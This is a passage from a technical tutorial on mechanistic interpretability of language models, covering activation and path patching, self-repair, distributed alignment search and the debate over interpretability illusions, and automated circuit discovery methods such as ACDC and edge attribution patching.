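A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the counterpart's value, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither input. Suppose the two activations are 6 and 2 (again invented numbers), so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $\lambda = -2$, twice as far past the midpoint as the counterpart's value. Replacing it with a dataset average of 3 gives −0.5. Neither dose is neutral, and both will differ from prompt to prompt.

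### From the residual stream to a single path

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces. Patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position shows where the information that distinguishes the two inputs is located in each layer. In the agreement example, the effect should be at "keys" in the early layers and at "cabinet" in the late ones. The layers where it moves are the place to look for the heads that transfer the information, so the next step is to patch the output of each head and MLP block in those layers.

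Patching a head changes every later component that uses its output, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head affects the model's output directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along the direct paths to one chosen target. These paths run through the residual stream and MLP blocks but not through other heads. Everything after the target then runs normally.

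When the target was the logits, three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) stood out because patching them greatly reduced the logit difference. These are the name movers. Wang and colleagues then targeted the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends. The important heads were now 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which influence the answer by steering the name movers away from "John".

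Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look identical in ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the technique into a method for stating and testing claims about where a model's behavior is located.

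### Necessity and sufficiency

The patches in the step-by-step example put clean values into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, putting values from corrupted sentences into a clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and show with two small circuits that the two directions can give completely different results.

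Suppose that in two circuits, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. All three have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1 (an AND gate). Putting the corrupted A into the clean run gives 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour fails. Putting the clean A into the corrupted run gives 1 AND 0 = 0, so the output doesn't change. In the second circuit, C is 1 if either A or B is 1 (an OR gate). The corrupted A doesn't change the output of the clean run, because 0 OR 1 = 1, and the clean A restores the behaviour in the corrupted run, because 1 OR 0 = 1.

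| Gate | Component patched | Corrupted value into clean run (necessity) | Clean value into corrupted run (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B | Behaviour fails | No effect |
| AND | C | Behaviour fails | Behaviour restored |
| OR | A or B | No effect | Behaviour restored |
| OR | C | Behaviour fails | Behaviour restored |

The necessity test misses both inputs of the OR gate, and the sufficiency test misses both inputs of the AND gate. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction will therefore overlook parts of many circuits.

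*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mismatch to classify connections. Connections that only the necessity test finds belong to AND gates, and those that only the sufficiency test finds belong to OR gates. Those that both tests find belong to ADDER gates, the paper's term for gates where the contributions add up. This works only if the two tests are equally strict; otherwise some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. In the language models studied, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function.

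A sufficient component may also be only a small part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Patching in the neuron's clean output restores the answer, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Patching in only the head's clean output doesn't, because the neuron's output also depends on "Peace". In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream after the last layer at the final position always gives an effect of 1, without showing which components produced the answer.

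*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations* (2026) patched sparse autoencoder features in real models to test whether they control a probe's predictions about how two words are related. For hypernymy, the relation of "animal" to "dog", the features were highly sufficient but not very necessary, which suggests that many features encode the relation redundantly. For the reverse relation, a small set of features was both sufficient and necessary. Because the experiment measured the probe's predictions, it doesn't show which features the model's own answers depend on.

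### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 Small when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name, and they called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal with a different setup, and the logit difference changed by 0.28, or 11% of the original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

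McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit with every later component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, this compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, causes models to develop backups, but this model was trained without it.

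Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary training text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution.

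Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. Zero ablation changes the size of the stream most, and in one case removing a helpful head this way even raised the correct token's logit. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

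Other compensation comes from components that were already opposing the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to oppose, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains most apparent self-repair. In four chat models judging whether statements are true, they varied the dose in one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, and measured how much each later unit contributed to it:

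$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the signal when it is present and stops when it is gone. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91), whereas a backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would show a jump.

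Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two percentages measure different things.

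Components often oppose each other even without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't be the cause of its backup heads.

If a counterweight was already cancelling 70% of a head's contribution, the small total effect of removing the head is its net contribution. If a dormant backup replaced 70% of that contribution after the removal, the small effect understates what the head did in the normal run. Measuring the later component's contribution before the removal helps distinguish the two cases, because a counterweight's contribution is already negative and a dormant backup's is near zero.

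### When patching has no effect

An important component can usually still be detected after partial compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so losing even a large fraction of the measured effect rarely changes which ones rank highest, though it can change whether a borderline component counts as important. An effect of zero is harder to interpret. The component may be unused, but it may also be one input of an OR gate, or a later component may cancel its output completely. Its activations in the two runs may also be nearly identical, so swapping them changes little.

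Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements can't always settle the matter. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, which is zero. Their solution is to remove the known heads first and see which other components become more important:

$$\text{growth} = (\text{effect of removal without the known heads}) - (\text{effect of removal with them})$$

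Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by this growth, which separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603. The backups did not stand out when they first removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage (AUROC 0.40). The method only finds backups for components the researcher already knows about, so it can't show that a component is never used.

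### What the patched vector carried

Patching transfers everything that differs between the two inputs, so even a large effect doesn't show which property was responsible. "Keys" and "key" differ in grammatical number, but they are also different words. Patching also can't reveal how the model processes what the inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts asking which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between the two can find components that distinguish the leaders, but not those that register that the answer is a country.

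Using several corrupted inputs can narrow this down. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what some early heads in the IOI circuit pass on when "John" appears for the second time. It could be the name itself or the position where the name first appeared. When they patched in outputs from sentences with a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads that use this information. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. The early heads therefore mainly pass on the position. (Patching only part of a vector, the subject of the next section, is another way to separate properties.)

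The result also applies only to inputs similar to those tested. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The heads that normally steer attention away from "John" now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences could not have revealed. Similarly, the backup name movers contribute little to the answer in IOI sentences, but Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in more general text with no heads removed.

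## Finding the subspace that carries a variable

To test whether a place in the model carries one particular variable, a researcher can patch only part of the activation there, and a probe suggests which part. Let $v$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at the same place for two inputs, the base and the source. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\, v$$

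The patched activation has the source's value along the direction $v$ and the base's value in every perpendicular direction. If $v$ carries only the subject's grammatical number, patching from "The keys to the cabinet" into a singular sentence should change the predicted verb from "is" to "are" and leave other predictions unchanged.

### Patching only what a probe found

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used this kind of patch to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B questions with four lettered options and trained a linear probe to predict which option was the answer. The probe became accurate in the middle layers at the newline that ends the list of options, before the word "Answer". When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the probe at that newline found the right option's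 position but not its new letter. In late layers, at the tokens just before the reply, it found the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option before finding its letter.

The probe could decode the winning option at the newline, but patching only the subspace spanned by its four weight vectors at that position had almost no effect on the answer. The effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the letter.

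Part of that null result is unsurprising. In one kind of corrupted prompt, only the letters had moved, so the winning position was the same in both runs and the patch had little to change. The prompts in which the option texts had moved are a better test, but even there the model could get the answer from other positions, such as the newline after each option.

Those earlier newlines did affect the answer. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe, with a single direction, to detect whether the option just before a newline was the right one. Suppose the answer, "white", is option A in the clean prompt but option C in the corrupted one. Copying the value along this direction from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, at the newlines after A and C, marks A as correct again. When the option texts had moved between prompts, this restored 75% of the lost logit for the clean answer in Llama and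 38% in Qwen. Copying the whole vector in Llama restored only 18%, probably because it also brought in the text of the wrong option.

Matching the options by text instead of letter restored nothing. Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is linked to the letter, but a direction that carries only correctness would give the same result, because "White" is correct in both prompts and copying its value from one to the other would change nothing.

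They also caution that a single direction may be too narrow to carry the variable. But using more directions does not always help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, that process images along one pathway to understand them and another to generate them. They deleted directions instead of swapping them. Deleting one direction taken from the generation pathway hurt spatial reasoning about text more than logical reasoning, by 16.8 percentage points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but none of the subspaces the researchers deleted there, whatever their size, had such a selective effect.

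### Stating the hypothesis as an algorithm

A patch is more informative if the researcher has predicted exactly what the output should become. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a framework for making such predictions, called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the model's computation and pairs each of its variables with a part of the network. An interchange intervention then sets one variable in the algorithm, and the matching part of the network, to the values they have for a different input, called the source input. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions have the same effect on both outputs.

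*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits. For the base input 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for the source input 30 + 47 it is 0. If the algorithm uses the source's carry when adding 17 and 25, its answer changes from 42 to 32. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, replaces the part that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, and checks whether the network also answers 32.

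The share of input pairs on which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{algorithm}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \text{network}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $X$ is the variable, $\Pi$ is the part of the network paired with $X$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

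The inputs have to separate the variable from others that would predict the same output. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues distinguish the position of the right option from its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D, and the source prompt labels them P to S and has the right answer in fourth place. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer D, and swapping in its letter should make the model answer S. If both prompts used the letters A to D in order, both swaps would predict D and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

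### Learning the subspace from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the subspace by training on interchange interventions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable, a layer and position, and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions of length 1. These are the first $k$ axes of a rotated coordinate system.
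3. Run the model on a base and a source, replace the base's values on those axes with the source's, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the output the algorithm predicts becomes more likely. The model's weights stay frozen.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

If the rows of the matrix $V$ are the $k$ directions, the patch is

$$h' = h_b + V^\top V (h_s - h_b)$$

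A made-up example with two neurons shows why the rotation is necessary. Let $n$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, let $t$ be 1 for the present tense and −1 for the past, and suppose the model stores both as $h = (n + t,\; n - t)$. The base is singular and present ("is"), so $h_b = (0, -2)$. The source is plural and past ("were"), so $h_s = (0, 2)$. Swapping only the number should produce "are".

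Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping the second gives $(0, 2)$, which changes tense as well as number, so the model outputs "were". Swapping only the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(2, 0)$, which means $n = 1$ and $t = 1$, and the model outputs "are". A direction across both neurons carries number, though neither neuron does by itself, and DAS can find that direction by rotating the axes.

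A probe could miss that direction. If every plural sentence in its training data were in the past tense and every singular one in the present, the second neuron alone would perfectly separate plural from singular. The probe could then pick the direction $(0, 1)$. Training on interventions would penalise this choice, because swapping along that direction produces "were" when it should produce "are".

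But DAS, unlike a probe, selects directions for their effect on the output, so an effect on the training pairs is not evidence that the model uses the subspace.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

One of MIB's two tracks compares methods for locating variables, on a wider range of tasks than earlier benchmarks such as CausalGym (2024), which covered linguistic tasks. It compares DAS with methods that select from features found without reference to the variable, either single neurons (here meaning any coordinates of the activation) or sparse autoencoder features. These methods still use interventions to select features, because they train a mask to maximise the same accuracy that DAS maximises. The remaining method swaps the whole vector. The track does not include ordinary probes.

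The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
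| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on average for every variable in the table, and the autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its features for the variable in question.

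The perfect scores for the letter are weak evidence that a method can isolate a variable. In a late layer, the vector at the last position may contain little besides the chosen letter, so swapping the whole vector is enough to produce the source's letter. The position of the answer is a better test, and at the best layer DAS scores 23 points higher on it than swapping the whole vector does.

The scores for the carry are poor, and in Gemma-2-2B they are no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry at all, or may encode it nonlinearly.

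### A patch through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a high score can mislead, because a patch can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

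The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third varies with the input and also affects the output.

Take the base $x = 1$ and the source $x = 5$. Patching the first unit alone gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output is still 1. Patching the second alone changes nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has the same effect as swapping the third unit, without touching it. The variation in the first unit makes the patch large, and the patch then pushes the second unit to a value it never has in a normal run. In general, the misleading direction is

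$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

MLP blocks can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then reduces to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. If a variable is present in the residual stream, some of those dimensions will probably vary with it.

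Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task, where heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small send information about the order of the two names to the name movers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in that block's hidden activation, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch without the direction's disconnected part. For the residual stream, they defined the disconnected part as the component that the name movers' queries cannot read.

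The middle column shows how much of the logit difference between the two names the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect.

| Patch at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
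| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation did not help. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. A successful patch of this kind therefore can't show that the block learned anything about the order of names.

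Alternatively, the MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch could separate them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any one block. But they expect to find such a direction in almost every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be strange if all of those blocks held signals that cancelled almost exactly. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything passed on at a position must go through it, and checking any result with other experiments.

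### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides regard as the right answer. Part of that unit's direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, also has no effect on the output, because $2 \cdot (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. When they removed this part and patched along the rest, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejected the right direction.

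That figure depends on leaving the shortened good direction at its reduced length. If the shortened good and illusory directions are both rescaled to length 1, each gives the full output of 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the good one. Either way, the test can't identify the good direction in the small network. This is less of a problem in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's hidden activation can affect the output.

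Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the small network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the third unit. In a transformer, the same rotation would mix the MLP block's activations with the residual stream. Whether the direction is an illusion therefore depends on whether heads and MLP blocks are the right units for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues think they are, because researchers have found that these components do different kinds of work. Wu and colleagues consider such directions facts about how networks represent things, and think a good method should be able to find them.

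They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since they often see much higher values, such as about 85% in a study of a larger model. The logit measure can also exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, so patching one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the difference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer.

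In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The objection to this experiment is stronger because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction need only match the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer" and may not work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 Small holds the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% in the residual stream after it, but only 4% in the MLP block. No single head in layer 8 scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the information jointly. However, a head can score zero and still contribute, because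 a patch that moves the logits without changing the answer doesn't raise accuracy.

### Nonlinear maps

DAS can only rotate the activation, but causal abstraction allows any invertible map between the activation and the variables. In an open competition based on MIB, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy from 75% to 83% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. A simpler version with less capacity did about as well on these variables, at 84%, 70% and 72%, but it did not improve on DAS for the carry, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%.

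Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may find variables that the model does not contain. They cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

In the addition example, suppose that every sum produces a different activation and that the network answers correctly without ever computing a carry. An unrestricted map can identify the sum from the activation, compute the carry and put it in the first coordinate. When the map turns the coordinates back into an activation after the swap, it can produce any unused activation for which the network answers 32, such as one very close to the activation for 10 + 22. The intervention then succeeds on every pair, although the map did all the arithmetic involving the carry.

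This resembles the problem of a powerful probe that learns the task itself, a comparison Arad and colleagues also make. The usual defence of probe results is to also test whether the model uses the information. That doesn't help here, because the intervention is itself that test, and the map can pass it by producing activations that lead to the right output.

To make the claim informative again, the researcher has to restrict the map before the search. With a linear map, success supports the specific hypothesis that the network encodes the variable along certain directions. But the search will miss a variable encoded in another way, as may have happened with the carry. A looser restriction would catch more of these cases, but it would also make success more likely to come from the map rather than the network. Running the same search on a network with random weights can show how much the map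 achieves alone, and the random MLP block in GPT-2 shows that even linear searches need this control.

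## Finding a circuit

Each patch described so far tests one place, route or variable that the researcher has already chosen. To describe how a model carries out a whole task, researchers look for a circuit. They found the first detailed circuits in language models through months of manual patching, and newer methods automate most of the search. Both approaches treat the model as a graph.

### The model as a graph

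Each head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so every component reads the sum of the embedding and all the outputs before it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding and $f_i$ is the function the component computes. Each term in the sum is an edge, a direct connection from $j$ to $i$. A head in the first layer therefore has an edge to every component in every later layer, not just to those in the next one.

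Most researchers give each attention head separate query, key and value inputs. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. In GPT-2 Small, the 12 heads in layer $\ell$ (counting from 0) have 36 inputs, each with edges from $1 + 13\ell$ earlier outputs. The layer's MLP block has one input, with edges from those same outputs and from the layer's 12 heads. Including the 157 edges into the logits, there are 32,491 edges in total.

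To cut the edge from $j$ to $i$, the researcher replaces $y_j$ with its value from a corrupted prompt, but only in the sum that $i$ takes as input. All other components still receive the normal $y_j$. A circuit is the set of edges left uncut.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for the indirect object task, which uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple way to get the right answer, "Mary", is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The table lists the groups roughly in the order they act.

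| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record the same position |
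| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | Take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these groups in the opposite order, starting at the logits and using path patching to identify which heads influence the ones already found. In the first round, they found the name movers and the negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

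The second round found the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), which act on the name movers' queries. They could be sending the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed one or the other, and the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the other name's position. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

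However, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the first one's position from somewhere else. Path patching into their values identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and two to the word after it. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys found three more heads with weaker versions of these attention patterns. The heads that attend to the word after the first "John" behave like induction heads, which researchers already knew from repeated text. When a word A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head at the next A attends to B. This requires information about which word came before B. Path patching into the induction heads' keys found two previous-token heads that supply it.

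A probe could not have produced this account. Probes at each layer might show that the repeated name becomes decodable at the second "John", and that "Mary" becomes decodable at "to" some layers later. But they would not show that the first fact leads to the second, or that it does so mainly through a position used to redirect attention. The circuit gives the steps, their order and the route from each to the next, and researchers can test its predictions with new interventions.

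The account is incomplete, though. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. The model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP block after the first, but not when they removed all of those blocks together. They also could not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John". In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, they again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these did not attend to the names, so the larger model may use a more complicated mechanism.

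### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the current component, cut one incoming edge and run the model.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If cutting the edge raised it by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
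4. Repeat for every incoming edge, then move to the next component.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68. But the results depend on the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result.

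The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. Suppose two heads feed an OR gate, so either one is enough. Removing the first head ACDC tests has no effect, so ACDC leaves it out. The second is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains one of the two heads, and which one depends only on the order.

Pruning one edge at a time can also leave unnecessary parts in the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that simplifies to three parts with the values $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the output is always $x_2$. Removing only one copy can change the output, so a one-at-a-time search keeps both, even though the first part alone is sufficient.

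### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, and $e$ is the value an edge carries, then cutting the edge changes $L$ by approximately

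$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The two forward passes give the difference in brackets, and the backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every component. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of $\Delta L$ and keeps the top $k$. KL divergence does not work as the metric because it is at its minimum when nothing has been cut, so every gradient is zero.

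The estimates are poor, explaining only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. Yet the method matched the manually found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues caution that those manual circuits are imperfect. They suggest using the fast method to discard most edges and ACDC to refine the rest.

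The approximation can fail when the metric is flat at the clean value. Suppose the metric is $L = \min(e, 1)$, where $e$ has a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of 0. Cutting the edge lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $e = 3$ is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and clean values. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. The average is 0.2, so the estimate is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$, much closer to the true −1. In a real model, the usual version blends the clean and corrupted input embeddings and computes the later activations from the blend. Another version blends the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

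*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five points, which makes the method five times slower than plain attribution patching. Two points were too few on one task, but three were enough on all the tasks tested. The scores still did not closely match the true patching effects, but ranking edges by them produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour well.

### Learning which edges to keep

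A third approach trains the choice of edges directly. Bhaskar and colleagues attach a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 to each edge, and let it mix the clean and corrupted values:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(z_{0i}\,y_0 + (1 - z_{0i})\,\tilde{y}_0 + \sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big)$$

where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the corrupted prompt. The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts the $z$ values to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of them to 0. At the end, the researcher rounds each one to 0 or 1. Because all the edges change together, the training can take account of how they interact.

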